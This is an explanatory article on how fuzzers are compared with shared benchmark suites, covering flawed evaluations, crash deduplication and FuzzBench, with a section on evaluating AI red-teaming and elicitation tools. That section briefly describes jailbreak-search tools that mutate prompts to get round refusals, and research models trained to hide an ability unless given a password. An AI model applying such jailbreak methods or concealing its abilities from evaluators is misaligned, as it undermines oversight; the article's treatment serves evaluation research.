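# Shared benchmark suites for comparing fuzzers, and what they teach about evaluating AI red-teaming and elicitation tools

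## What is a fuzzer, and what does comparing two of them involve?

Fuzzing is a method of testing software. A program, the fuzzer, generates large numbers of inputs, runs another program (the target) on each of them and watches for failures such as crashes. The word dates from 1990, when Barton Miller and colleagues used "fuzz" for a program that fed streams of random characters to other programs, as Manès, Han and colleagues (2018) recount in their survey *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*. The method is now routine. According to *AIJon* (2026), the developers of the Linux kernel and of the Chromium browser fuzz their code to catch bugs before users meet them. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has helped to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 open-source projects, by the count in Abarajithan, Ma and colleagues' *SoK* (2026), a review of fuzzing for computer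 hardware. (The title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in security research.)

Theory is little help in deciding which of two fuzzers is better, so researchers run experiments, and they have plenty to compare. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in a survey also titled *SoK*, counted 289 fuzzing papers at seven leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, and most such work proposes some improvement. To make these experiments comparable, several groups have assembled benchmark suites, which are shared collections of programs on which anyone can run any fuzzer. The question of which tool searches better now also arises for software that looks for harmful behaviour or hidden ability in AI models.

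### The fuzzing loop

Most modern fuzzers follow a procedure that *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) sets out in pseudocode. The user supplies one or more example inputs, called seeds. The fuzzer picks an input from its store, mutates it by changing some of its bytes, and runs the target program on the result. If the run shows behaviour that no earlier run showed, the fuzzer adds the mutated input to its store so that it can be mutated again. The fuzzer repeats this process until it reaches a goal, such as a first crash, or runs out of time.

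The example here is a toy image parser, a program that reads a picture file and lays out its pixels in memory. A valid file starts with the four characters TOY1, followed by one byte for the width, one for the height, one that marks compression (0 for no, 1 for yes), and then the pixels. If the file is compressed, the parser reads the next byte as a repeat count and writes the pixel after it that many times. The programmer forgot to check that the repeated pixels fit into the memory reserved for the picture. The seed is a valid, uncompressed 16-byte file that holds a three-by-three picture of black pixels, each stored as 0.

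The fuzzer replaces one random byte of the seed with a random value and runs the parser. Most changes either alter a pixel's colour or make the parser reject the file by spoiling its opening characters. About one try in 4,096 (1/16 × 1/256) turns the compression byte into a 1. The parser then runs code that no earlier input reached, so the fuzzer keeps the file. Nothing goes wrong yet because the repeat count is still 0. When the fuzzer later mutates that file, about one change in 17 raises the repeat count above 9, and the parser writes past the end of its memory.

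This bug needs two changes together, so a fuzzer that always went back to the original seed and changed one byte would never find it. If it changed two bytes at a time, it would hit the right pair with suitable values about once in 32,000 tries. Keeping the halfway input reduces this to several thousand tries. The gap grows with each further condition that guards a bug, because the expected number of tries multiplies across conditions for a fuzzer that discards halfway inputs, but roughly adds up for one that keeps them.

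Coverage is the amount of code that the inputs have executed, and it is the usual test of whether a run showed something new. AFL++, a widely used fuzzer, records the jumps between blocks of code and roughly how often each one occurs. It keeps an input that produces a new jump or a count in a new range. Coverage alone would not have got the fuzzer past the opening characters, because four random bytes spell TOY1 only once in about 4.3 billion tries. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) gives similar odds to explain why blind mutation rarely gets through a specific check. A valid seed removes the problem. Manès and colleagues describe another solution, in which the compiler splits the comparison into single bytes so that each correct character counts as progress.

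What a fuzzer observes also determines its "colour". A black-box fuzzer observes only the target's outward behaviour, in the simplest case whether it crashed. Grey-box fuzzers such as AFL++ also collect some information from inside the run, typically coverage, that takes little computation to gather. A white-box fuzzer analyses the code itself. On the toy parser, it would work out that the compression byte must equal 1 and the repeat count must exceed width times height, then solve for a file that meets both conditions. This analysis is slow, and faster fuzzers often find more bugs. Klees and colleagues cite a 24-hour comparison on one set of programs in which AFL, the grey-box predecessor of AFL++, found 68 bugs and a tool that analyses code this way found 16. The boundaries between the colours are loose, and Manès and colleagues say they used their own judgement to classify some fuzzers.

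Fuzzing also needs a way to decide whether a run counts as a failure, which testers call an oracle. The simplest oracle is the operating system, which reports when it stops a program for a fatal error, but this misses many failures. If the toy parser writes a byte or two too far, the extra bytes may land in memory that the program owns, and the parser will finish normally with a damaged picture. Sanitizers address this by having the compiler build checks into the target. The best known, AddressSanitizer, keeps a map of valid memory and checks it before each access. Manès and colleagues report that it slows programs by 73% on average and catches many, but not all, unsafe accesses. A parser that silently swaps red and blue would pass every memory check, so a tester needs a specification or a second parser to compare with to notice the error.

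### The parts of a comparison

Suppose a researcher changes how a fuzzer picks its next saved input and wants to show that the change helps. Marcel Böhme and colleagues were in this position in 2016 with AFLFast, a variant of AFL. Klees and colleagues list the choices a researcher must make in such an experiment.

A comparison needs a baseline, the existing tool that the new one must beat. Böhme's group used AFL, which is the natural choice when the new tool is a modification of the old. *AIJon* describes a system in which a language model adds annotations to a program's source code to guide the fuzzer. The annotated runs did not do strictly better than plain AFL++. Annotations by human experts performed about the same, so the problem seems to be the idea rather than the language model.

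The targets represent all the programs that future users might want to test. Böhme's group tried six. A fuzzer is meant to find bugs, so the obvious measure of success is the number of distinct bugs it finds. Many researchers have counted crashes or coverage instead, because a single bug can produce thousands of crashing inputs and sorting them by cause is slow.

Both fuzzers also need the same seeds, running time and hardware, and readers need to know what these were. AFLFast and AFL started from an empty file and ran for 6 hours in some experiments and 24 in others. Klees and colleagues recommend at least 24 hours, because a fuzzer that leads early can fall behind later. In their own experiments, they tied each run to one processor and always tested a given program on the same machine.

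Chance also affects the comparison, because mutation is random and two runs of the same fuzzer with the same settings can differ widely. On *nm*, a small utility that lists the names in a compiled program, Klees and colleagues had one AFL run that produced just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run that produced around 800. Over 30 runs of each, though, the median was 400 for AFL and close to 1,250 for AFLFast. A comparison therefore needs repeated trials (complete runs of one tool on one target) and a statistical test of how easily chance could have produced the difference.

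Klees and colleagues use the Mann–Whitney U test, which assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. In effect, it pairs every trial of one fuzzer with every trial of the other and counts the wins. If fuzzer A finds 5, 9 and 12 bugs in three trials and fuzzer B finds 4, 6 and 7, A wins seven of the nine pairings. The test then gives the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the two fuzzers were equal. The share of wins, written Â₁₂, measures the size of the advantage and is 7/9, or 0.78, in this example. Ties count as half a win, and a value of 0.5 means neither fuzzer has an advantage.

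### Shared suites and two traditions

If every group makes these choices alone, nobody can compare results across groups. Klees and colleagues found that this was normal in the field and asked for an independent benchmark suite, like the SPEC suite that engineers use to measure computer performance.

Open-source programs are suitable for comparing fuzzers partly because coverage recording and sanitizers usually depend on instrumentation, extra instructions that the compiler inserts when it builds a program from source code. Having the source also lets anyone build the same version of a target, read the code around a crash to find its cause, and rerun an experiment years later. Libpng, the common library for reading PNG images, is a real counterpart of the toy parser. It was a target in 19 of the 150 papers that Schloegel and colleagues examined closely, and it is included in Magma, a suite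 of real software with known bugs.

*The Impact of Magma*, by Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026), reports that by September 2025 other developers had made 108 copies of the Magma suite to work on and proposed 78 changes, and at least 45 papers had used it. These figures are good evidence that people find the suite usable and worth repairing, but they don't show whether its rankings predict success on other software. Developers can also tune a fuzzer to the programs in an open suite, which is why Klees and colleagues wanted part of any standard suite to change frequently.

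Schloegel and colleagues divide fuzzing suites by what they measure. Google's FuzzBench compares fuzzers by the code coverage they achieve, while Magma and the older LAVA-M, whose bugs are artificial, compare them by the bugs they find. Fuzzers search for failures, so they can prove that a bug exists by producing an input that triggers it, but they cannot prove that a program has no bugs.

SV-COMP, the annual Competition on Software Verification, compares verifiers rather than fuzzers, though it often appears in lists beside these suites. Verifiers are tools that try to prove that a program has a stated property on every possible input, or to find a violation. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) defines a verification task as a program, a property and an expected result. The property might be that the program always terminates, or that it never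 reaches a certain function. The 2026 contest ran 61 verifiers for C on 36,402 tasks. For many of these tasks, the expected result is that the property holds, which a fuzzer cannot establish.

The two traditions meet in a sister contest, Test-Comp, which takes its programs from the same public repository but compares test generators. *Evaluating Tools for Automatic Software Testing* (Beyer, 2026) reports on 21 generators and 16,217 tasks. In 1,895 of the tasks, the program contains a bug, and a generator earns a point if one of its tests exposes the bug when a separate tool reruns the test. In the other 14,322, the score is the fraction of the program's branches that the tests execute. A new entrant in 2026, AFL-to-TC, brought AFL into the contest and scored 1,082 on the bug tasks, against 1,486 for the winner, FuSeBMC. Each run had 15 minutes of processor time, about a hundredth of the 24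 hours that Klees and colleagues recommend, so the scores are weak evidence of how the tools would do in longer searches.

### From programs to AI models

A red-teaming tool searches for inputs that make an AI system behave in ways its developer forbids. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), the tool usually takes a list of harmful requests, transforms each one, for example by adding a suffix or putting it into a code, and sends it to the target system. A judge, which may be a person, a rule that matches certain phrases, or another model, then decides whether the reply counts as a successful attack. The tool's attack success rate (ASR) is the share of forbidden goals for which it succeeds. Several of these tools contain a recognizable fuzzing loop. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) lists PAIR, in which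 one language model refines an attack based on the target's replies, and LLM-Fuzzer, which mutates templates of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). *ORFuzz* (2025) uses the loop to find the opposite fault, acceptable requests that a model wrongly refuses.

An elicitation tool is a method for getting a model to show its full ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives carefully written prompts and access to external tools as examples, and says the purpose is to avoid underestimating what a model can do. An evaluator who elicits badly may conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability it actually has. *The Elicitation Game* compares elicitation methods on language models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, so the researchers knew in advance what a good method should find.

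Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, has parts that look much like a fuzzer's. It starts from more than 170 short written scenarios, which are called seeds in the documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. An auditor model turns a seed into a conversation with the target of up to 30 turns and can roll the conversation back to try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of up to 38 qualities. Anthropic has since handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people across the industry will regard its results as neutral. Klees and colleagues had a similar reason for wanting a suite that no fuzzer's developer controls.

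Side by side, the parts pair off like this:

| Fuzzing a program | Testing an AI model |
|---|---|
| Program | Model, with its settings and surrounding software |
| Input file | Prompt or conversation |
| Seed file | Starting request or scenario |
| Crash detector or sanitizer | Judge |
| Coverage | No settled counterpart; some tools use the target's replies |
| CPU hours | Queries, tokens or money |

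Each row is a hypothesis, and some are more plausible than others. Pairing CPU hours with queries requires little more than that both are limited budgets. Pairing the crash detector with the judge is a bigger assumption, because the operating system records fatal errors, while a judge has to interpret text and can produce both false positives and false negatives.

Hardware engineers have already tried adapting software fuzzing to chip designs. Abarajithan and colleagues reviewed 52 hardware fuzzers and concluded that the oracles, guidance and input generation methods that work for software do not always transfer. The feedback that commonly guides these fuzzers is a poor match for the behaviour engineers want to check, so a fuzzer can make measurable progress without ever exposing a failure. Failures are also harder to notice, because a faulty chip design rarely crashes the simulator that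 runs it, just as a harmful reply does not crash a language model. Chip engineers therefore have to write an explicit check for every class of failure they hope to find, and they miss any class they leave out.

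## What goes wrong when researchers choose their own tests?

Two surveys, six years apart, examined how researchers compared fuzzers when they made every choice themselves. For the earlier one, Klees and colleagues started from ten influential fuzzing papers, followed citations in both directions and collected 32 papers from 2012 to 2018. They recorded each paper's targets, baseline, trials, seeds, time limit and measure of success, and found problems in every evaluation. A flawed method can still produce a correct conclusion, so they also tested whether such flaws change results. They ran AFL and AFLFast on five programs for more than 50,000 CPU hours, generally with at least 30 trials of 24 hours per configuration, and varied choices that AFLFast's developers had held fixed.

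Schloegel and colleagues drew their 150 papers at random from the 289 they had counted, and read how each one ran its evaluation. The random draw makes the 150 a fair sample of fuzzing research at leading conferences. The team then tried to reproduce claims from eight papers and could not fully confirm them. They had picked these eight because the evaluations caught their attention during the reading, so the failures are good evidence of how comparisons go wrong, but not of how often they do.

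### Targets and seeds

The median paper in the 2018 survey tested seven real programs. That small number would matter less if researchers had all tested the same seven, but even the most popular choices appeared in only four papers, in three different versions. These came from binutils, a set of utilities for handling compiled programs that includes *nm*. The later survey found the same pattern in 150 papers, which used 753 different targets. Of these, 576 (76%) appeared in only one paper, and 61% of the papers used no benchmark suite. Two groups that both claimed to beat AFL had therefore usually done so on different programs.

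AFLFast shows how self-chosen tests can mislead. Its developers found crashes in three of their six targets, all from binutils. When Klees and colleagues repeated the tests on those three, they got broadly the same favourable result. They also tested two programs from other fuzzing papers, the video tool FFmpeg and the image converter gif2png, and AFLFast had no statistically significant advantage on either. On FFmpeg, its median was slightly lower than AFL's (369.5 crashes against 382.5). Readers of the original paper could not have known that AFLFast's advantage might depend on the kind of program.

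Adding programs to a suite shows that a ranking changes but doesn't explain why. *Fuzzing* (2022), a paper on how a benchmark's properties affect its outcome, recommends reporting each result with the conditions that would change it. Researchers can find these conditions by varying one property of the benchmark and holding the others constant, but this is hard to do with real programs, which differ in many ways at once.

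The choice of seeds can matter as much as the choice of programs. In trials that started with an empty file, AFLFast found a median of more than 1,200 crashing inputs on *nm*, far more than AFL. When Klees and colleagues gave both fuzzers a small compiled program as their seed instead, AFLFast found 24 and AFL found 23.

Klees and colleagues got an even stranger result on FFmpeg when they tested a version of AFL with coverage tracking switched off, which makes it a black-box fuzzer. It found no crashes when it started from an empty file, but a median of 5,000 when it started from one generated video file, compared with 102 for ordinary AFL and 129 for AFLFast. A researcher who tried only one of these seeds could have concluded either that coverage feedback was essential or that it was harmful. The choice of seed doesn't always change the conclusion, though. On *cxxfilt*, another binutils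 program, AFLFast found more than twice as many crashes as AFL with either seed.

AFLFast's developers told Klees and colleagues that they had used an empty file as the seed because it was an easy way to control for a major variable. Anyone can reproduce an empty file exactly and give it to any program that reads files. But the usual advice is to start from small valid files, which get the fuzzer past the target's opening checks. Klees and colleagues recommend testing several kinds of seed, including the empty one, and publishing the files.

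Half of the 150 papers in the later survey did not disclose which seeds they used. Eight papers gave different seeds to different fuzzers, in three cases because of how the fuzzers worked. Different seeds can give one fuzzer a head start, as one of the reproductions found with PolyFuzz, a fuzzer for software that mixes programming languages. For a Python image library, PolyFuzz's published files contained 58 seeds for PolyFuzz and 39 for a rival, Atheris. Schloegel and colleagues could not rerun the comparison because the PolyFuzz team had not released its modified version of Atheris, so they measured how much code each set of seeds covered before any fuzzing began. PolyFuzz's seeds covered 814 edges (jumps between blocks of code), while the seeds for Atheris covered 218.

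The PolyFuzz researchers replied that they had given every fuzzer the same seed files from the benchmarks but had not kept them. Without those files, nobody can check whether the published comparison was fair.

### Time limits and computing power

When *nm* was fuzzed with three real files as seeds, which fuzzer did better depended on when the experiment stopped. After 6 hours, AFLFast had found a median of 4 crashes and AFL had found none. After 24 hours, AFL had found a median of 14 and AFLFast 8. Both differences were statistically significant, so a researcher who stopped at 6 hours and concluded that AFLFast was better could not have corrected the mistake by adding more trials.

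A fuzzer's progress is uneven partly because bugs tend to cluster in particular parts of a program, and the fuzzer finds none of them until it reaches those parts. On *gif2png*, AFL's median crash count was still zero after 13 hours but had reached 39 after 24 hours. Klees and colleagues counted crashes in these experiments, and they acknowledge that the swings might be smaller or larger in a count of distinct bugs.

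Researchers have often chosen a time limit without giving a reason. Several papers that used the LAVA suite stopped after five hours, possibly because the paper that introduced LAVA had done so. A long trial contains the results of every shorter one, so Klees and colleagues ask researchers to report the final score and also plot performance over time. Even 24 hours may be too short for some tools. Skyfire, a seed generator, took several days to show a clear advantage over AFL.

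Fuzzers that run for the same time may still get different amounts of computation. Schloegel and colleagues found that 74% of papers divided computing resources fairly, and could not tell for another 15%. Eight papers divided resources unequally, and one gave the new fuzzer twice as many processor cores as the fuzzers it was compared with. In four others, the new tool had extra time to analyse the program or prepare seeds before timing began. Another paper gave each fuzzer the same number of executions of the target instead of the same amount of time, which hides differences in speed. Only one of the eight gave the extra resources to an existing tool.

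These figures leave out human work. If a team spends weeks tuning its own fuzzer and then runs the others with default settings, it has also divided resources unequally, but readers are unlikely to notice.

### Weak baselines

Thirty of the 150 papers left at least one relevant leading fuzzer out of their comparisons, and four left out the tool they had modified. Using an outdated version of a competing fuzzer can distort a comparison in the same way, and it is harder to spot because the fuzzer's name still appears in the results.

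This may be what happened with FuzzJIT, a fuzzer for the compilers in browsers' JavaScript engines. Its 2023 paper reported 16% to 33% more coverage than Fuzzilli, an established tool, on three engines. When Schloegel and colleagues repeated the measurement, FuzzJIT covered 2% to 12% less than Fuzzilli. They suspect that the original comparison used an old copy of Fuzzilli that came with a benchmark suite, while FuzzJIT builds on a newer one. If so, some of the reported gain came from improvements to Fuzzilli. FuzzJIT's developers did not respond to a request for help, so this explanation is still a guess.

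DARWIN also raises the problem of telling which part of a new tool is responsible for an improvement. It uses an evolutionary algorithm to adjust how often it applies each kind of mutation during a run. The paper, which won a distinguished paper award in 2023 at NDSS, a leading security conference, reported the highest median coverage on 15 of 19 FuzzBench targets. In the reproduction, DARWIN still ranked first overall, but its lead was statistically significant on only 4 of 18 targets.

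The reproduction team then built a baseline that the original paper lacked. They replaced the evolutionary algorithm with random choices, changed at regular intervals, and left the rest of DARWIN unchanged. The two versions did not differ significantly. This suggests that much of DARWIN's advantage over AFL comes from something simpler than the evolutionary algorithm, although ten trials per target could miss a small benefit from it.

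According to *DARWIN-eval*, fuzz-evaluator's public record of the reproduction, DARWIN's developers objected that FuzzBench switches on an option that the paper had not used and that worsens performance. The reproduction team switched it off and reran the experiment on the full set of targets, which produced the results above. In a separate test on seven targets, the option made no significant difference to any of them.

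### Conditions that favour the new tool

MemLock, which Wen, Wang and colleagues presented in 2020, looks for inputs that make a program use up its memory. A common cause is runaway recursion, in which a function keeps calling itself and each unfinished call takes up space in a region of memory called the stack, until the stack is full and the program crashes. MemLock therefore uses memory consumption as feedback in addition to coverage. Wen and colleagues tested it on 14 programs and reported that it found substantially more of these bugs than AFL and five other fuzzers. Independent reviewers had examined the published code and awarded it badges for being available and reusable.

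Schloegel and colleagues found that that code lowered the stack limit for one target, *flex*, which the MemLock paper did not mention. A smaller stack overflows sooner, so the lower limit makes the bugs that MemLock looks for easier to trigger. The team ran the experiment with and without the lower limit, and MemLock produced the claimed crashes only with it.

The authors disclosed the general practice in *MemLock's Benchmark* (2019), their public collection of test cases, which advises anyone who cannot reproduce a bug to reduce the memory limits, for example by setting the stack to 4,096 kilobytes. Such a limit might be sensible in a study of small devices. But readers of the paper had no reason to suspect that the crashes in *flex* depended on it.

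Schloegel and colleagues also traced the crashes on three targets to their causes, using a developer's patch and manual inspection. MemLock had produced far more "unique" crashes than AFL under AFL's built-in rule, but they came from only three bugs, while AFL had found four. The rule treats crashes as different when they execute different code, and MemLock's preference for deep chains of calls may generate many variants of the same fault. The crash counts were therefore poor evidence for MemLock, though a difference of one bug across three programs is too small to show that AFL is the better tool.

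A less damaging discrepancy is that the paper suggests MemLock is a modification of AFL, but the code derives from PerfFuzz, itself a modified AFL. Wen and colleagues included PerfFuzz in their comparison, so readers could still see a result against the proper baseline. MemLock also finds real faults. Its project site reports that developers had patched 12 of the vulnerabilities it found, although the reproduction team noticed that six of the catalogue entries credited to it describe a single bug.

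The FishFuzz reproduction found a bias in how the original evaluation measured coverage. FishFuzz records coverage inside the sanitizer's added checks as well as in the target's own code, so it keeps inputs that reach new parts of those checks. Other fuzzers discard such inputs. The original evaluation measured every fuzzer's coverage on FishFuzz's version of the program, which favored FishFuzz by counting the extra coverage from those inputs. On *cxxfilt*, FishFuzz covered 8.44% more edges than AFL++ when measured this way, but only 1.69% more when measured on a standard build.

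### Fuzzers that need a goal

A directed fuzzer tries to trigger a bug at a chosen line of code as quickly as possible. Developers use directed fuzzers to test code they have just changed or to reproduce a reported crash. Researchers usually score these tools by how long they take to expose a particular bug. To do this, a researcher has to decide which line the fuzzer should target and which crashes count as that bug.

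In *Evaluating Directed Fuzzers*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied how much these decisions matter. They reviewed 14 papers, then ran five tools on 12 known bugs, with 160 trials of up to 24 hours for each pairing of tool and bug. The experiments took 30 CPU-years.

Papers often identify a bug only by its CVE number, its identifier in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but a catalogue entry does not always correspond to one line of code. CVE-2016-4492 covers two crashes a few lines apart in the same function, and a researcher could reasonably aim at either. Of the 12 papers that used bugs from the catalogue, six gave only the numbers. The table shows the median time to exposure, in seconds, under different choices for two bugs.

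| Choice | AFLGo | Beacon | WindRanger | SelectFuzz | DAFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2016-4492, aim at the first crashing line | 373 | 333 | 2,460 | 432 | 787 |
| CVE-2016-4492, aim at the second crashing line | 332 | 499 | 339 | 581 | 149 |
| CVE-2016-9831, accept crashes at one line | 1,418 | 1,069 | 487 | 1,777 | 1,218 |
| CVE-2016-9831, accept crashes at six lines | 159 | 155 | 155 | 200 | 93 |

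For the first bug, changing the line cut WindRanger's time from 41 minutes to less than 6 and moved DAFL from fourth place to first. The second bug lets the program read or write past the end of an array, and where it then crashes depends on how its memory is arranged. The original report shows a crash at one line, but Kim and colleagues argue that crashes at five other lines have the same cause. Counting those crashes moves DAFL from third place to first.

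Instead of listing lines, researchers can rerun each crashing input on a repaired version of the program. If the crash disappears, the input must have triggered the repaired bug. This only works if the repair is complete, and the developers needed two attempts to fix CVE-2016-4491. Judged by the first patch, DAFL looked like the best tool. It succeeded in 63 of 160 trials, while each of the other four tools succeeded in 16 or fewer. Judged by both patches, the other four each succeeded in at least 158 trials and DAFL in only 71. Four of the study's five authors had created DAFL, so they had nothing to gain from this correction. Only 5 of the 14 papers they reviewed described the sorting of crashes in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

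Preparation time is a particular problem here because most directed fuzzers analyse the whole program before they start. On one bug in *cxxfilt*, AFLGo needed 226 seconds of fuzzing and Beacon needed 248. But Beacon's analysis had taken well over an hour, so its total was 4,881 seconds against AFLGo's 429. On a bug in another program, Beacon was faster overall because its analysis took 10 seconds and AFLGo's took more than 5 minutes. Kim and colleagues argue against leaving this time out as a one-time step, because developers change their programs often and each change can require a new analysis.

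### When the critics make the mistake

Re-evaluations can have the same weaknesses as the studies they check. MLFuzz (Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller, 2023) re-evaluated fuzzers that use machine learning. It concluded that NEUZZ, which uses a neural network to decide where to mutate an input, did not have the advantage over AFL originally reported. NEUZZ's developers responded with *When Revisiting is Wrong!* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2024), which attributes this result to errors in MLFuzz's code and set-up.

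The most serious error concerned speed. Fuzzers can run much faster if they keep the target program open and feed it one input after another, instead of restarting it for each input. NEUZZ did not support this mode, so the MLFuzz team wrote a patch to add it, but the patch never set the variable that switches the mode on. NEUZZ therefore ran in the slow mode while the other fuzzers ran in the fast one, which can make a fuzzer as much as 10 or 20 times slower. The team then reported that machine-learning fuzzers were orders of magnitude slower than others.

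She and her colleagues list three more problems. A wrong function name crashed part of NEUZZ during the 24-hour trials, and the MLFuzz team recorded its coverage at the time of the crash as the final result. The team also trained the neural network on files derived from several seeds, although NEUZZ's design calls for one seed. Finally, the team collected test cases from only one of the two folders where NEUZZ stores them.

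After correcting these errors, She and colleagues found that NEUZZ covered more code than AFL on all four programs they tried. Its lead ranged from about 2% on *curl* to 34% on *freetype*, and the two fuzzers ran at about the same speed. This comparison is weak evidence for NEUZZ because its own authors ran it, with five trials on each of four programs. Their case against MLFuzz is stronger because they point to specific lines of code that anyone can inspect.

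She and her colleagues also complain that the MLFuzz team never asked them for help with the patch. Schloegel and colleagues did contact the researchers behind all eight papers they examined, and five groups answered. DARWIN's case shows that an author's correction can improve an experiment even when the results still don't support the original claim.

### Has practice improved?

Some habits had improved by the 2024 survey. In 2018, Klees and colleagues criticised 11 of 32 papers for stopping experiments after about six hours or less. Of the 150 papers in the 2024 survey, 56% included at least one experiment that ran for 24 hours. Publishing code has also become normal, and researchers did so for 74% of the 289 papers.

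Conferences increasingly let independent reviewers inspect this code and award it badges, but the badges are easy to overrate. MemLock, FuzzJIT and FishFuzz all had one. Most badges certify only that the code is available or runs. Two of the conferences also offered to reproduce a paper's results, and only 16 of the 57 eligible papers passed.

There is less evidence about the period since 2024. In *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks*, Paaßen and Davi (2026) report that the old faults have spread to fuzzing for Rust, a newer programming language designed to prevent memory errors. They found that earlier Rust studies ran too few trials, set short time limits, used a single set of seeds and sorted crashes unreliably. They give examples rather than a new count, and take their field-wide figures from the 2024 survey, so their paper shows that the problems persist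 but not whether they have become rarer.

Paaßen and Davi's own, more careful comparison used 1,200 CPU days. They ran three Rust fuzzers on 20 projects, with 30 trials of 24 hours and both ordinary and empty seeds. No fuzzer did best on every project. *afl.rs* clearly beat the other two on a text-search library but did worse than both on a library for graphics code. A group that tested only one of these libraries could have ranked *afl.rs* first or last, depending on which one it chose.

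A much larger experiment bears on whether the reported improvements have added up. *A Systematic Review of Integration and Reproducibility of Fuzzing Research into AFL++* (2026) spent 645,000 CPU hours measuring how AFL++, which continually incorporates ideas from published research, has changed over the years. It found that the fuzzer's ability to explore new program behaviour had plateaued. We would expect a plateau if many of the published gains were specific to the tests their authors chose, but also if the test programs had little reachable code left to explore.

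## Should success be counted in crashes, coverage or bugs?

People run fuzzers to find bugs, but sorting crashing inputs by cause is slow, so researchers have often relied on quicker measures. In the 2018 survey by Klees and colleagues, only about a quarter of the 32 papers counted bugs directly. Most counted crashing inputs after software had removed likely duplicates, and 14 measured coverage. In their 2024 survey, Schloegel and colleagues found that 77% of papers measured coverage and 71% compared fuzzers by the bugs they found.

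### Crashing inputs

AFL counts a crash as unique if the run contains a jump between blocks of code that no earlier crash contained, or lacks a jump that every earlier crash contained. This makes some sense, because different bugs usually involve different code. But a program can often reach the same bug by several routes. Klees and colleagues give the example of a program that takes one of two branches, depending on whether its input starts with the letter *a*, and then calls a function that always crashes. The program has one bug, but AFL reports two unique crashes.

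To measure the overcounting in a real program, they needed to know which crashes shared a cause. They used developers' fixes to find out, as Kim's group later did for directed fuzzers, and attributed two inputs to the same bug if the same fix stopped both from crashing the program.

The target was *cxxfilt*, which turns the encoded names in compiled C++ code back into readable ones. Klees and colleagues collected every change made to its source files in the years after the release they had fuzzed, and built the program after each change, which gave them 812 versions. They then ran 57,142 crashing inputs from their AFL and AFLFast trials on every version and recorded which versions each one still crashed. AFL had labelled all these inputs unique within their trials.

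A crash can disappear even when nobody has fixed the bug, because an unrelated change to the memory layout can hide it. The team therefore built every version with sanitizers and treated any error the sanitizers reported as a crash. They also read each change that had stopped a crash, in case it fixed several bugs. One change had imported a batch of fixes from another copy of the code, and they split it into five fixes.

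Nine fixes accounted for all but about a hundred of the 57,142 inputs. Three of the nine bugs caused 98% of the crashes, and every trial found all three. The crash count therefore mostly measured how often a fuzzer hit those three bugs.

Crash counts made the evidence that AFLFast finds more bugs than AFL look much stronger than it was. AFLFast produced many more unique crashes, with a Mann–Whitney p-value of 10⁻¹⁰, which practically rules out chance. But it found only slightly more bugs per trial, and the p-value for that difference was 0.066, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. AFLFast may still have a small advantage, because no trial found more than eight bugs and differences in such small counts are hard to detect.

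### Stack hashes

The other popular way to remove duplicates uses the call stack, the list of functions that a program has started but not finished when it crashes. A stack hash is a short code computed from the most recent entries, usually three to five. Crashes with the same hash count as one bug.

Klees and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a few lines of code. Two functions, *f* and *g*, both call *format*, which corrupts text. *Format* passes the text to *prepare*, which passes it to *output*, where the program crashes. A hash of the last three entries in the call stack covers *output*, *prepare* and *format*, so the crashes correctly count as one bug. A hash of five entries also includes *f* or *g*, so they count as two. A hash of two entries covers only *output* and *prepare*. If another faulty function corrupts text before calling *prepare*, its crashes will get the same hash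 as those from *format*, and two bugs will count as one. The right number of entries depends on where the fault lies, which the researcher doesn't know in advance.

The team tested three-entry hashes on the *cxxfilt* crashes, which they had already sorted by cause. The table gives the results for the nine bugs.

| Bug | "Unique" crashes | Stack hashes | Hashes that also appear in other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
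| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 | 40 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 232 | 15 | 14 |
| A | 228 | 9 | 7 |
| C | 106 | 24 | 3 |
| I | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Klees and colleagues counted 595 stack hashes for the nine bugs, which is 66 times the true number. AFL's rule gave more than 6,000 times the true number. Stack hashing can also lose bugs. About 16% of the hashes came from more than one bug, and bug G had no hash of its own, so a researcher who kept one crash per hash could have discarded bug G as a duplicate. This is a serious fault in a comparison, because every trial found the three common bugs and only the rarer ones could show a difference between the two fuzzers.

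Stack hashing seems to overcount bugs much more in some programs than in others. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) used a version that also compares the type of error, which reduced 341,595 crash reports from 24 programs to 409 groups. Two professional engineers then merged duplicates by hand, leaving 235 bugs, so the automatic count was less than twice the final one. However, the engineers were looking for groups to merge and may have missed groups that mixed several bugs.

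### How FuzzBench measures coverage

Researchers can skip this sorting by measuring coverage. The main shared platform for doing so is FuzzBench, which Google released in March 2020. *FuzzBench* (Metzman, Szekeres and colleagues, 2021) explains how it works. To enter a fuzzer, its developer writes about 100 lines of code that specify how to compile a target for the fuzzer and how to start the fuzzer. The default targets are more than 20 programs from OSS-Fuzz.

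FuzzBench builds a separate copy of each target for each fuzzer, because fuzzers need different instrumentation, and one more copy for measuring coverage. Each trial runs on its own cloud machine with one processor core and 3.75 gigabytes of memory. By default, every fuzzer gets 20 trials of 23 hours on every target.

Every 15 minutes, FuzzBench copies the inputs the fuzzer has saved. Other machines replay them on the measurement copy and record which branches they execute. The measurement copy uses the Clang compiler's coverage counter, which none of the fuzzers use for guidance. Using a separate counter prevents the kind of bias that affected the FishFuzz evaluation, where researchers measured every fuzzer on a build made for one of them.

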